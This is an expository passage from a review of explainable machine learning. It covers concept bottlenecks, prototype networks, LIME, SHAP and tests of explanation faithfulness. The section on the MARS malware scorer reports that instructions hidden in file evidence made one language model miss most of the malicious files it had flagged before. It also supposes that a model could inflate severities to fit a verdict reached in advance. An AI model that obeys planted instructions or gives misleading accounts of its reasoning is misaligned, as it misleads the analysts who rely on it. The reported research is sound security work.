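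This happened in their experiment, which used data generated from 1 + x1 + x2 + x1 × x2 plus noise. The original network's predictions were nearly as accurate as the noise allowed. In one test case where both features were small, the true slopes were 0.667 and 0.905, but the network gave weights of −0.005 and 0.009 and put almost all of its prediction in the starting score. A reader would have concluded that neither feature mattered.

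Their remedy is local fidelity regularization. During training, the program creates artificial cases on the line between a training case and a neighbour of the same class. It scores each artificial case twice, first with the full network and then with the original case's weights held fixed, and penalises the squared difference. For example, the network that gives x1 a weight of 3 and x2 a weight of 0 at (2, 3) scores an artificial case at (2, 3.5) as 7, but the fixed weights give 6, so the penalty is 1. The slopes would give 7 and incur no penalty. In the experiment above, training with this penalty produced weights of 0.656 and 0.913.

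Hammer and colleagues also ran a benchmark with known answers, measuring how far each list's predictions differed from the network's real response to small changes. On data with sudden steps, the error fell from 3.95 for the original design to 0.13 with the penalty. LIME and SHAP, applied to an ordinary network, had errors of 3.20 and 4.38. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, since its training directly reduces almost the same error. On measures of feature order alone, it scored about the same as the others.

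Hammer and colleagues describe the result as a guarantee of faithful explanations, which is too strong. A penalty makes errors smaller without ruling them out, and the artificial cases always lie between two members of the same class. If someone asks what would have moved their case into a different class, the penalty may not have covered the relevant changes. Hammer and colleagues do acknowledge that a list of single features cannot separate out the effect of a combination.

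### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

In the designs above, each line of the list refers to a column in a table. Nobody wants a list of 50,000 pixels, so a concept bottleneck model first estimates human-named concepts and then computes the class scores from them. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced the design in 2020. If c_j(x) is the estimated value of concept j and the last layer is linear, then

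z_k = b_k + v_k1 × c_1(x) + v_k2 × c_2(x) + …

The weights v are the same for every input. Training needs class and concept labels for each example, and it penalises errors in predicting both.

A bottleneck version of the letter sorter might have the concept "the customer wants a refund". An opaque network processes the letter and estimates the concept's value at 0.9. The concept has a weight of 2.0, so it adds 1.8 to the Returns score. If a clerk sees that the letter says "I don't need a refund", she can set the value to zero, and the Returns score will fall by 1.8. Neither the sum nor the correction shows which words led the network to 0.9.

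A more serious problem is leakage, which occurs when a concept's value carries information that its name does not describe. Anita Mahinpei and colleagues demonstrated it in 2021 with handwritten digits. Their model had only two concepts, whether the digit is a 4 and whether it is a 5, and its task was to tell even digits from odd ones. Both concepts are false for the other eight digits, so the concepts should not help to classify them, but the model still did better than guessing.

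It could do so because the estimates are rarely exactly zero. Suppose the network estimates "is a 4" at 0.04 for a picture of a 6 and at 0.01 for a picture of a 7. If the last layer has a weight of 200 and a starting score of −5, the score for "even" is 3 for the 6 and −3 for the 7, so both answers are right. But the explanation for the 6 includes "is a 4: +8", although the picture does not show a 4. If a person corrects the value from 0.04 to 0, the score drops to −5 and the answer becomes wrong.

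Madsen and colleagues classify leakage as a failure of interpretation because the arithmetic is right but the concept's name is inaccurate, as with the "sports" concept that also carried information about gender. Leakage is also a predictable result of training, since penalizing wrong classes favors any concept value that helps predict the class, whatever the concept is called.

Rounding every concept to 0 or 1 works for the digits above, since 0.04 and 0.01 both become 0. But a network can still switch a concept on for the wrong reason when that helps it predict the class, and with many concepts the pattern of ones and zeros can carry a lot of extra information. Mahinpei and colleagues found that the obvious remedies did not fully solve the problem.

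Another approach adds a second, unnamed channel to the bottleneck for information outside the named concepts. Aya Abdelsalam Ismail and colleagues did this in 2024, with a penalty on overlap between the channel and the named concepts. Steerling-8B builds on this idea with a much larger vocabulary. Its makers used a program to collect hundreds of millions of tags from documents and merge them into more than 33,000 concepts, each with a short label, a one-sentence description and a set of typical words. The unnamed channel reduces the training pressure to encode extra information in the named concepts, but it doesn't prove that a concept's value represents only what its description covers. A model could also send most of its evidence through the unnamed channel, so the size of this remainder matters here too.

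In *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series*, Abeywickrama, Eldele and colleagues (2026) form concepts without using any class labels. Their system, ConceptTime, classifies recordings such as brain waves and movement data. They first train a network to forecast the next reading, then freeze its parameters. ConceptTime cuts each recording at the moments when the forecast was most wrong and describes each segment by how it compared with the forecast. This distinguishes, for example, a flat stretch after a spike, which is a surprise, from an identical-looking one after a quiet interval. ConceptTime then groups the segments into 8, 16 or 32 clusters, which serve as the concepts.

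Abeywickrama and colleagues call the concepts immune to leakage because only the final classifier learns from the class labels. This does prevent the leakage that Mahinpei and colleagues found, in which training on the classes distorts the concepts, but smaller sources of leakage remain. Abeywickrama and colleagues chose the number of segments and the kind of description by checking classification accuracy, which lets a little information about the classes into the concepts. Each segment also has a degree of membership in every cluster, and these values can contain more information than the cluster's name suggests, especially since people name the clusters afterwards.

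ConceptTime's class score is also not an exact sum of concept contributions, because its final classifier is a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, rather than a linear layer. A user can see which concepts the classifier received, but not how much each contributed to the score.

### Matching parts of a picture

Concept labels are expensive, and a concept such as "red tail" doesn't show where in the photograph the network found it. Prototype networks explain a picture by comparing it with training pictures. The best known, ProtoPNet, learns a set of typical parts for each class. For a new photograph, it measures how closely some part of the image matches each typical part, then adds up the weighted similarities to get the class score. The explanation pairs patches from the new photograph with patches from training pictures, and the reader is meant to see that the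 two patches in each pair, such as two birds' heads, look alike.

The similarities are the terms in the sum, but the displayed patches are less reliable. The network compares internal features arranged in a coarse grid, often about seven squares by seven, and the program enlarges the matching square to mark a region of the photograph. In a deep network, a single square can respond to much of the picture, so the marked region may show the head when the branch on the far side produced the match.

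Wolf, Kavak and colleagues (2025) recount in *SIC* how several groups have documented this problem. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2021 that ProtoPNet's explanations can mislead. Others built a benchmark to measure the misplacement. In earlier theoretical work, Wolf and two of his co-authors showed that a deep convolutional network cannot guarantee that a grid square corresponds to a particular place in the image. The same argument applies to several later prototype networks.

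One approach is to classify many small patches of the image separately and combine the results, as BagNet does. The evidence credited to a patch must then have come from that patch. However, BagNet cannot use how the parts of the image are arranged, and it does not show which pixels within a patch mattered.

B-cos networks trace the score back to individual pixels. They replace the ordinary weighted sum in each layer with

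output = |cos(x, w)|^(B−1) × (w · x)

where w is a weight vector of length 1, w · x is the ordinary weighted sum, and cos(x, w) is 1 when the input and the weights point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. B is a number that the designer chooses, and a larger B shrinks the output more when the two do not line up. For a given image, the factor in front is just a number, so each layer amounts to a table of weights. Multiplying the tables together gives one weight per pixel for the class score, and the pixel contributions add up exactly.

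However, these weights change with the input, so the x1 times x2 problem returns. For example, a single unit with B = 2, weights (1, 0) and inputs (3, 4) has a cosine of 0.6 and a weighted sum of 3, so its output is 1.8. In the list, the first input contributes 1.8 and the second contributes nothing. But setting the second input to zero raises the cosine to 1 and the output to 3, so the second input was lowering the output by 1.2.

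SIC, the system that Wolf and colleagues propose, joins the two designs. It represents each class by a few real training photographs, which it selects by clustering all of that class's photographs after every round of training. The class score is

z_k = b + the sum of (similarity to each of the class's photographs) / T

where b and T are constants. A B-cos network computes the features that go into the similarities. The user sees how similar the new picture is to each reference photograph, and a map of the pixels responsible in both. SIC does not need to assume that a grid square corresponds to a place in the photograph, which answers the main objection to ProtoPNet. It also learns a separate yes-or-no answer for each class, so nobody can shift all its scores without changing the predictions.

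SIC barely recognised a cat in a photograph that showed only half of its face. The maps for the reference photographs show why. They concentrated on the eyes, and the new photograph contained only one. In a reference photograph for "TV/monitor", the keyboard in front of the screen contributed strongly, which suggests that the network had learned to rely on objects that usually accompany a monitor.

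Wolf and colleagues define a faithful explanation as one that satisfies six axioms, and they prove that SIC's explanations do. One axiom requires the contributions to add up to the score, and another requires an input that never affects the score to get a contribution of zero. None of the axioms requires the contributions to predict how the score changes when someone removes part of the picture, so a B-cos unit can satisfy them and still behave as in the example above.

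Wolf and colleagues' own tests on FunnyBirds, a set of computer-generated birds with removable beaks, wings, feet, eyes and tails, support this. SIC scored 0.99 for ignoring the background and 0.97 for completeness, but only 0.72 for correctness, which measures whether removing the most important parts lowers the class probability accordingly. BagNet scored about four points higher on correctness. The researchers suggest that the measure may be partly responsible for the low score, because it adds up contributions over a part without adjusting for the part's size.

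SIC's maps for a new picture show only the pixels that support the class. They leave out the evidence against it, so the contributions shown may not add up to the score.

### Claims scored by a fixed rule

A language model can supply the items on the list in ordinary sentences. Choi (2026), in *MARS*, applied the idea to malware, software written to do harm. A program collects evidence from an unfamiliar file, such as the text and web addresses inside it and the system functions it can call. A language model turns the evidence into separate claims and gives each one a category and a severity from 1 to 5. A fixed rule then computes the score:

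score = sum over all claims of (category weight × severity multiplier)

Choi set the category weights by hand. For example, suspicious use of system functions has a weight of 2.2, a network indicator has a weight of 1.0, and a sign that the file is harmless has a weight of −1.5. The multipliers for severities 1 to 5 are 0.55, 0.75, 1.0, 1.25 and 1.5. Each file gets a single score instead of one for each class, and two cut-offs divide the scores into benign, suspicious and malicious.

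Suppose the language model makes three claims about a file:

| Claim | Severity | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| It imports functions used to inject code into other programs | 4 | 2.2 × 1.25 | +2.75 |
| It contains an unknown web address | 2 | 1.0 × 0.75 | +0.75 |
| It has a trusted publisher's signature | 3 | −1.5 × 1.0 | −1.50 |
| Score | | | 2.00 |

Choi fitted the lower cut-off separately for each language model and set the upper one at twice that value. The file would be classified as suspicious if these claims came from Qwen3.5-397B, whose lower cut-off is 1.75, but as benign if they came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose lower cut-off is 6.1. An explanation therefore needs to include the cut-offs as well as the contributions.

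Everyone can see the rule, and anyone with the stored claims can repeat the calculation. Choi did this for 9,456 stored results and got the original label every time. For 2,366 of them, the provider had already withdrawn the language model that wrote the claims. An organisation can also change the rule and rescore its old files without calling a language model again. When Choi applied the software's default rule instead of the one used in the experiment, only 49.5% of the labels stayed the same, so the labels appear to depend heavily on the choice of rule.

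Nobody can replay the step from the evidence to the claims. Choi gave 59 files to three language models ten times each. Depending on the model and the type of file, between 50% and 86% of the files got the same label in all ten runs. Choi also hid instructions to the language model in the evidence from malicious files. Gemini 2.5 Flash then failed to flag 28 of the 44 files it had flagged before, while GLM-5.2 still flagged all 64 that it had flagged before. The arithmetic was always correct, but the explanation for each missed file added up claims that the hidden text had probably changed.

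The language model may also reach its verdict before it generates the claims. If that verdict is "malicious", it could assign severities to match, and raising a claim's severity from 3 to 5 increases its contribution by half. This would be a form of leakage, because numbers meant to describe single observations would also reflect the overall verdict. Choi did not test for this, and says that the scoring procedure does not reveal the model's internal reasoning. No expert checked whether the claims were true. In an optional second stage of MARS, a language model marks each claim as supported or unsupported, but the experiment's scoring rule ignores those marks, and the same kind of model may well repeat its own mistakes.

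### The designs against the five conditions

All of these designs show terms that the program actually added to compute the score, so they meet Madsen and colleagues' requirement of nativeness. They differ mainly in whether the listed terms predict the effect of a change (agreement), whether training covered such changes (validity), whether their names are accurate (interpretation), and how much of the score they account for (coverage).

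| Design | Nativeness | Agreement | Validity | Interpretation | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainable boosting machine | Yes | Exact for changes to features, using the curves and all pair terms | Only for combinations of features that the training data contain | Good, if the column names are accurate | Full, if the list includes every term and the starting score |
| Input-dependent weights | Yes | Not assured | As above | Names are accurate, but a contribution may belong to another feature | Full |
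| Input-dependent weights with local fidelity regularization | Yes | Approximate, for small changes | Best between similar cases of the same class | Better, but combinations remain hidden | Full |
| Concept bottleneck with a linear last layer | Yes | Exact for changes to concept values, not to the input | For concept values that occurred in training | The weak point, because of leakage | Full, or partial with an unnamed remainder |
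| Prototype network | Yes for similarities, doubtful for the displayed patches | Exact for changes to similarities, not to the picture | Not assured for pictures with parts removed | The weak point, because the patch may be in the wrong place | Full for similarities |
| SIC | Yes | The sum is exact, but the effect of removing parts is not | Not assured for photographs with parts removed | Shows where the evidence is, and leaves its meaning to the reader | Partial, because the maps omit negative contributions |
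| MARS | Yes | Exact for changes to claims, not to the file | No issue for the rule, which has no training | Unchecked | Full for the score, nothing on how the claims arose |

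## Explaining an opaque classifier after training, and testing the result

The designers of those classifiers planned the explanation before training, which is often no longer possible. Suppose the mail company buys a sorter from a supplier who lets clerks only submit letters and read the resulting scores and probabilities. The company can still learn a good deal by submitting altered copies of a letter and seeing how the output changes. Two of the most widely used explanation methods, LIME and SHAP, can work this way.

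### LIME and the neighbourhood of one letter

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which approximates a classifier around one input with a weighted sum. The program works in five steps:

1. It describes the input as a list of parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a letter or patches of a photograph.
2. It makes altered copies by removing random parts. For a photograph, it greys out the patch.
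3. It runs the classifier on every copy and records the probability of one class.
4. It gives each copy a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the copy's distance from the original and σ is a width that the user chooses.
5. It selects a limited number of parts and finds the contributions that best reproduce the recorded probabilities, counting errors on nearby copies more heavily.

Suppose the supplier's sorter happens to be the simple one with "refund" and "late", although the clerk can't know that. A letter with two words has only four possible copies. With weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.25 for copies missing no words, one word and both, the result is:

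| Words in the copy | Weight | Probability of Returns | LIME's sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| "refund" and "late" | 1 | 0.532 | 0.529 |
| "refund" | 0.5 | 0.598 | 0.605 |
| "late" | 0.5 | 0.161 | 0.168 |
| Neither | 0.25 | 0.258 | 0.244 |

The sum starts at 0.244, adds 0.361 for "refund" and subtracts 0.076 for "late". It fits closely but not exactly, because each word's effect on a probability depends on the other word. The contribution of "late" is negative because the program explained the probability, as LIME normally does. If it had recorded the Returns score instead, it would have recovered the sorter's own contributions, 2.0 and 0.5.

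The weights also affect the contributions, which become +0.356 and −0.082 if all four copies count equally. The change is small here, but it can be large for a classifier whose output changes sharply near the input. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful weighted sum in such a case, and they suggest measuring the error on the altered copies and showing it to the user. They also note that the list of parts limits what LIME can explain. For example, if a classifier labels sepia photographs "retro", no list of patches will show that it relies on the sepia tone.

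LIME can still expose a bad classifier quickly. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. It was right on 94% of new messages, but LIME's explanations of its predictions included words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group.

### SHAP and the average letter

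SHAP estimates Shapley values. The program starts with an input whose features are all unknown and reveals them one at a time, recording how the expected class score changes at each step. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the score when that feature is revealed, taken over every possible order.

For an additive classifier with independent features, the answer is simple. Write the class score as

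z = b + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + … + f_d(x_d)

and let v(S) be the expected score when the program knows only the features in the set S. If the features are independent, the known ones give no information about the rest, so each unknown feature contributes its average term, E[f_j]:

v(S) = b + (sum of f_j(x_j) for features in S) + (sum of E[f_j] for features not in S)

Revealing feature i replaces E[f_i] with f_i(x_i) and leaves everything else alone. The change is the same in every order, so the average is too:

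Shapley value of feature i = f_i(x_i) − E[f_i]

SHAP compares each word with the average letter, whereas the sorter's own table compares it with the word's absence. Suppose half of the company's letters contain "refund" and a fifth contain "late". On average, the two words contribute 1.0 and 0.1 to the Returns score, so the average score is 1.1. For a letter with both words, SHAP adds 1.0 for "refund" and 0.4 for "late" to that average, giving a score of 2.5. A letter without "late" gets −0.1 for the missing word.

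Interactions between words make the values harder to use. In the modified sorter, either word alone adds 0.5 to Returns, but the two together add 2.5. The words play identical roles in that formula, yet with the same word frequencies as before, "refund" gets 0.70 and "late" gets 1.30. This is because "late" is rarer, so a letter that contains it differs more from the average. Deleting either word when both are present lowers the score by 2.0, which matches neither value.

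When features are correlated, the result again depends on whether the program fills in the unknown features or averages over cases that match the known ones. Suppose half of the letters contain both words and the other half contain neither. Filling in unknown words at their usual frequencies still gives each term minus its average, +1.0 for "refund" and +0.25 for "late", but it requires scoring letters with only one of the words, which the company never receives. If the program averages over matching letters instead, knowing whether one word is present is enough to know whether the other is, so each gets 0.625, although the original sorter adds four times as much for "refund" as for "late".

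The calculation also becomes slow as the number of features grows, because d features form 2^d possible sets, more than a million for 20 features. Kernel SHAP samples some of the sets and fits a weighted sum to the results, much as LIME does, but it weights the samples differently. For decision trees, TreeSHAP uses the structure of the trees to calculate the values faster.

With so many choices, different methods often give different explanations. Sarpong and Commey cite a study in which Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

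### One surrogate for several classes

LIME's weighted sum is a surrogate, a simple model that imitates an opaque one. LIME fits a separate surrogate for each class, and the resulting lists can be hard to combine. *LIMEtree* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) gives the example of a photograph that a classifier labelled "tennis ball" with 99.28% probability, with golden retriever and Labrador retriever as the next most likely classes. LIME's list for each class used a different selection of patches, and a user could not tell from any one list which class would become the most likely if the probability of "tennis ball" fell.

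LIMEtree fits a single decision tree to the probabilities of all the classes a user asks about. Each branch depends on whether a patch of the image is visible, and each leaf holds one number per class. The user can therefore ask for a comparison directly. For instance, covering the ball changes the classifier's answer to golden retriever, with a probability of 97%.

Sokol and Flach measured how far each surrogate's numbers were from the classifier's on photographs with patches blacked out. For the top three classes in a large set of photographs, the weighted squared error was 0.0272 for LIME and 0.0048 for a tree limited to two-thirds of its maximum depth. A tree of full depth had no error because it stores the classifier's answers. A photograph divided into eight patches has 256 altered versions, and the full tree has a leaf for each. The zero error applies only to these versions. Sokol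 and Flach compare the full tree to extreme overfitting, but they argue that users can read short comparisons from it without looking at the whole tree. For tables of data, even the full tree had some error, because "absent" can stand for many different values of a feature.

When an input can have several labels at once, White (2026), in *Right Labels, Wrong Reasons*, proposes a surrogate called FLEX that covers the whole set of inputs. It uses only the inputs and the classifier's yes-or-no answers. For each label j, it calculates

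weights = (S + γI)^(−1) × (average input with label j − average input without it)

where S records how the features vary together, pooled over all the labels, and γI is a small addition that keeps the calculation stable. Multiplying by the inverse discounts features that vary a lot anyway or overlap with others. A positive weight means that a feature counts towards the label and a negative weight means that it counts against it. FLEX lists only features whose averages differ significantly between the two groups.

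Pooling helps with rare labels. In a set of Enron emails with 53 labels and 1,001 features, each label had an average of 64 positive examples. White measured how often the surrogate ranked an email that the classifier had labelled above one that it had not. It did so 99.4% of the time with pooling and 81.4% when each label had its own calculation. With pooling, the figure was never below 90% across five datasets and six classifiers. However, White fitted and scored FLEX on the same examples, which inflates its results. On one set of protein data, the classifier had not assigned up to three-quarters of the labels that FLEX assigned. And because FLEX never receives the class scores, its weights show how the labelled inputs differ from the others, not what the classifier added to a score.

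White also proposes treating the lack of a single dominant feature weight as a warning that a classifier may have got a label right for the wrong reasons. On two of the five datasets, classifiers agreed significantly more about the top feature when one weight dominated. The other three showed the same tendency, but it could have been due to chance. However, agreement on a feature doesn't make it a good reason. The horse recogniser relied on a copyright tag, which could easily have had the dominant weight.

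### Removing what the explanation lists

A deletion test checks a program's list of features by removing them from the most important to the least and recording the score after each step. For the letter with both words, deleting "refund" and then "late" takes the Returns score from 2.5 to 0.5 and then to 0, an average of 1.0. A list that ranked "late" first would give 2.5, 2.0 and 0, an average of 1.5. The better list has the lower average because the score falls sooner. An insertion test starts with an empty letter and adds the words in order of importance, so a high average is better.

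Both tests check only the order of the features, so a list that gave "refund" 100 and "late" 1 would score as well as the correct one. Other tests compare each feature's listed contribution with the change in the class score when that feature is removed. If they use a correlation, they still can't detect a list in which every number is ten times too large.

Researchers who work with text often use two related measures. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the class probability after removing the highlighted words, and sufficiency is the fall after keeping only those words. If an explanation of the Returns probability highlights "refund", its comprehensiveness is 0.532 − 0.161 = 0.371. Its sufficiency is 0.532 − 0.598 = −0.066, where a low value is good. The two measures can conflict. If a classifier responds to "fever" in either of two fields, and both contain it, an explanation that names only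 one field has perfect sufficiency but zero comprehensiveness.

In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) applied a deletion test and four other measures to explanations from LIME, Kernel SHAP and one-at-a-time feature removal on 32 datasets. They compared cases that every model predicted correctly with cases that every model got wrong. Explanation quality did not consistently follow predictive performance, so a correct prediction is little evidence that its explanation is good. Quality seemed to depend more on the complexity of the dataset and the distribution of its features.

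A more direct test is to explain a model whose terms are already known, such as a logistic regression, and compare the explanation with those terms. This catches simple mistakes, such as sign errors. In one mode, the standard LIME software stores its coefficients in one place and a copy with reversed signs in another. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, found that using the obvious one reversed the sign of every contribution. They now run LIME on a model whose output rises with a certain feature and check that the feature's coefficient is positive.

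The test is valid only if the explanation is compared with the correct values. Potyka and colleagues compared SHAP's contributions with a logistic regression's weights, which are different quantities. A method that succeeds on a simple sum may still fail on a network with many interactions, where nobody knows the correct values.

### Inputs unlike anything in training

The main objection to removal tests is that an input with features removed may be unlike anything in the training data, as with the grey square over the dog's head. The score could fall because the evidence is gone or because the classifier responds oddly to the altered input, and a deletion test can't distinguish between the two. LIME and many forms of SHAP rely on the same kind of altered inputs, so their explanations may pass the test by describing that odd response.

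An engineer can instead remove the features that an explanation ranks highest from every training example, train a new classifier and measure how much accuracy falls. The altered inputs are then no longer unfamiliar, but the engineer is testing a different classifier. For example, the flu program reads only the first of two identical fever fields, so an explanation that names the first field is correct. But if the engineer removes that field and retrains, the new program will use the copy and lose no accuracy, so the explanation will appear to be wrong.

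The other response is to include removal in the original training. The engineer replaces random sets of words with a special marker and trains the classifier to predict the class from the rest. A letter with "late" hidden is then an ordinary input, as Madsen and colleagues' validity condition requires. But the training has to match the test, because a classifier trained with a tenth of the words hidden may still respond oddly when a test hides nine-tenths.

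Training with hidden words also changes what removing a word measures. A classifier that predicts well from incomplete letters will learn to infer a missing word from the others. If "refund" usually appears with "faulty", hiding "refund" may barely change the score, and the drop measures only what the word adds to the rest of the letter. A user may want to know exactly that, but it isn't the number a simple sorter adds for "refund". This remedy also doesn't help a company that has already bought an opaque sorter, since it would need a new one.

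### Rebuilding the predictions from the explanation

Selbæk and Hammer propose testing an explanation by using it alone to predict the model's output, which should be possible if the explanation describes how the model uses its features. The test doesn't remove anything from the inputs it scores. They turn each explanation into one curve per feature, read off each curve's value for a new case, and add the values. They adjust only the overall level, so a clever fitting procedure can't make a poor explanation look accurate.

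Selbæk and Hammer tested four methods. A partial dependence curve shows the model's average output when a feature is set to a given value in every case and the other features keep their original values. Accumulated local effects instead change the feature slightly, in cases that already have a similar value, and add up the resulting changes in output. Both methods produce curves directly, but SHAP and LIME give numbers for single cases, so Selbæk and Hammer sorted the cases by feature value into 20 groups and averaged the contributions in each. LIME's numbers in this setting are slopes, so they multiplied each one by the feature's distance from its average before averaging the contributions.

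The match between the rebuilt predictions and the model's own is expressed as

R² = 1 − (squared error of the rebuilt predictions) / (squared error of always predicting the model's average output)

A value of 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than the average. A negative value is worse than the average.

Selbæk and Hammer used 13 real datasets, on subjects such as wine quality, spam and the strength of concrete, and nine synthetic ones with known relationships between the features. Eight of the real datasets had two classes and five had a numerical outcome. On each dataset, they trained random forests, gradient-boosted trees, neural networks and support vector machines with curved boundaries. They repeated everything on 20 random splits of the data and measured R² on cases that the explanation methods had not used.

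To check that the test responds to the content of an explanation, they scrambled each curve, keeping its values but assigning them to the wrong feature values. They also tried giving each curve a fitted multiplier. These are the averages for the real datasets:

| Explanation | R², intact | R², scrambled | R², intact with fitted multipliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.798 | −0.416 | 0.823 |
| Accumulated local effects | 0.713 | −0.741 | 0.806 |
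| Partial dependence | 0.702 | −0.654 | 0.805 |
| LIME | 0.540 | −0.218 | 0.762 |

Every scrambled explanation scored below zero, so the test depends on the shapes of the curves. SHAP scored significantly higher than the other methods, while accumulated local effects and partial dependence did not differ significantly from each other. LIME improved the most with fitted multipliers. Its procedure shrinks the coefficients, so much of the information is present but on the wrong scale.

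Another control makes the differences look smaller. Selbæk and Hammer sorted the model's own predictions by feature value and averaged them, without using any explanation. With fitted multipliers, these curves reached an R² of 0.781, close to the results for partial dependence and accumulated local effects and only 0.042 below SHAP. They write in their introduction that the control lost to every explanation method, but it beat LIME, whose corresponding R² was 0.762. Much of a high R² can evidently come from knowing how the output varies with each feature on average.

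#### Why the ranking depends on the data

Selbæk and Hammer prove that when features are independent, the sum of the partial dependence curves is the best additive approximation of the model, so any remaining error comes from interactions. In an extreme case, the output is x1 times x2, and the two features are independent with mean zero. Both curves are then flat, the prediction rebuilt from them is always zero, and R² is zero, even though the curves are correct.

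The results on synthetic data were consistent with the proof. SHAP scored slightly lower than partial dependence on all five designs with independent features, by 0.005 on average. On the real datasets, where features are related, SHAP scored higher on 12 of 13, by 0.096 on average. SHAP's first place is therefore not a general property of the method.

Correlation between features made partial dependence much less accurate for some models. When Selbæk and Hammer set the correlation between every pair of features to 0.85, fitted multipliers improved R² by 59% for neural networks and 38% for support vector machines, but by 7% or less for the two kinds of tree model. They suspect that smooth models give extreme outputs for the unrealistic combinations of features that partial dependence requires, whereas trees can only return values near those they learned. They did not test this explanation,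 but it fits the objection about unfamiliar inputs. They also excluded one real dataset because the partial dependence result for a single support vector machine was so poor that it dominated the averages. As they acknowledge, this removed the clearest real example of the failure their theory predicts.

#### What rebuilding cannot measure

An explanation can reproduce a model's predictions accurately and still credit features the model doesn't use. The flu program described earlier, for example, ignores the second of two identical fever fields. An explanation that gives each field half the credit will reproduce every prediction perfectly, as long as the fields match in the test data. The error would show up only if someone deliberately changed one field without changing the other.

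An explanation also can't score higher on the test by describing an interaction, since the test adds one curve per feature. With SHAP and LIME in particular, a user sees the list of contributions for one case, but the test averages contributions over many cases with similar feature values. Its score is therefore weak evidence of whether any single list is faithful.

Selbæk and Hammer point out that their test doesn't measure whether people can understand an explanation either. A method that spreads the evidence over 40 features could score well and still be useless to a clerk. Finally, the classification results concern the probability of one of two classes. Selbæk and Hammer considered using log odds, which suit a sum better, but random forests often output probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, whose log odds are infinite. Replacing these with finite values distorted the results. So the study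 doesn't show how well any of the methods explains a margin between two of many classes, although it measures how much accuracy an additive model loses.

### Quality measures that preferred damaged explanations

The scrambled curves can also be used to check measures of explanation quality, since a damaged explanation should score worse than the intact one. Selbæk and Hammer tested six measures this way, damaging explanations by scrambling them or adding one of three levels of random noise. They counted how often the intact version scored better on each measure, which would happen 50% of the time by chance.

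| Measure | What it rewards | Correct, average of all damage | Correct, scrambled curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | Contributions that match the effect of replacing random sets of features | 98.0% | 99.8% |
| Rebuilt predictions (R²) | Curves that reproduce the model's output | 96.7% | 99.5% |
| Max-sensitivity | Explanations that change little when the input changes slightly | 95.8% | 95.6% |
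| Infidelity | Contributions that predict the effect of small random changes | 73.8% | 34.7% |
| Sparseness | Contributions concentrated on few features | 34.6% | 29.1% |
| Complexity | Contributions concentrated on few features, measured differently | 32.4% | 28.3% |

The difference between the first two rows could be chance, and Selbæk and Hammer don't claim that their measure is the best. Infidelity usually detected noise but rated the scrambled curves above the originals about two times out of three. Selbæk and Hammer attribute this to the fact that infidelity depends on the size of the contributions, which scrambling preserves.

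The damaged version scored better on sparseness and complexity at every level. Adding noise tends to enlarge the contributions of a few features by chance, which makes the list look more focused. Neither measure is meant to test faithfulness, and Pereira and colleagues report complexity as a separate property. But a reader who sees complexity in the same table as faithfulness may assume that a better score means a better explanation, when here the better score more often went to the worse explanation.

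Selbæk and Hammer acknowledge that their method of damage may favour measures based on curves, including their own. Damaging the contributions for single cases could change how the measures rank. Even so, a measure of faithfulness shouldn't give higher scores to scrambled curves than to intact ones.

### A surrogate for essay scores

Hemenway and Wolfe (2026), in *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models*, applied a similar principle to models that grade school essays. They first checked whether a surrogate could reproduce the scores and only then looked at the features it used. They trained six versions of DeBERTa, a language model, one for each combination of three writing prompts and two qualities, Expression and Conventions (grammar, usage and mechanics). Each prompt had about 12,700 essays. These models output a numerical grade instead of a score for each class, but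 the problem of explaining them is the same.

A separate program computed 61 features of each essay, such as sentence length, variety of vocabulary and the overlap between neighbouring sentences. Hemenway and Wolfe then tried four ways of predicting DeBERTa's grades from these features.

| Surrogate | Share of the variance in DeBERTa's grades reproduced |
|---|---|
| Six groups of features chosen from theory | 33–57% |
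| Groups of correlated features | 26–55% |
| Statistical factors | 43–86% |
| Random forest using all 61 features | 81–95% |

The random forest was scored on new essays and the other three models on the essays used to fit them, so the forest did best despite facing a harder test. The result shows the risk of choosing a surrogate because it is easy to read. An explanation based on the six tidy groups would have left at least 43% of the variation in the grades unexplained.

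Hemenway and Wolfe used SHAP to find out which features most affected the forest's predictions. A measure called cohesion strength ranked first for all six models. For each prompt, 75% to 90% of the top 20 features for Expression were also in the top 20 for Conventions. They then compared the most important features with the official grading criteria. Features that matched the criteria made up 90% to 95% of the importance of the top 15 for Expression, but only 12% to 18% for Conventions.

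DeBERTa may grade grammar using something other than grammar, but the study can't establish this. SHAP explains the forest, and the forest imitates DeBERTa using features that DeBERTa never receives. The program's grammar features were crude, with only a limited check of subject-verb agreement. If DeBERTa responds to grammatical errors that the program can't detect, the forest has to rely on whatever features tend to accompany them. One researcher also decided which features matched which criteria, and nobody checked those decisions independently. Hemenway and Wolfe name all three possibilities and say their data can't distinguish them.

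Cohesion strength combines the overlap between sentences with the number of sentences, so it partly measures length. Longer essays are often better in several ways, so a surrogate can reproduce many grades from cohesion strength without showing what DeBERTa responded to. A researcher could test this more directly by correcting the grammar in a set of essays, leaving their length and content unchanged, and checking whether DeBERTa's Conventions grades rise.

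## Accuracy compared with opaque models

Hemenway and Wolfe had to guess what DeBERTa responds to because nobody can read its grading rule. If a readable model graded essays equally well, a school could use it and read the rule instead of guessing. The main factual question in the long dispute over opaque models is how often such a model exists.

### Rudin's argument and the replies

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for readable models over opaque ones, or "black boxes", in her 2019 paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Her argument, which concerns decisions such as bail, parole and medical treatment, rests on two premises.

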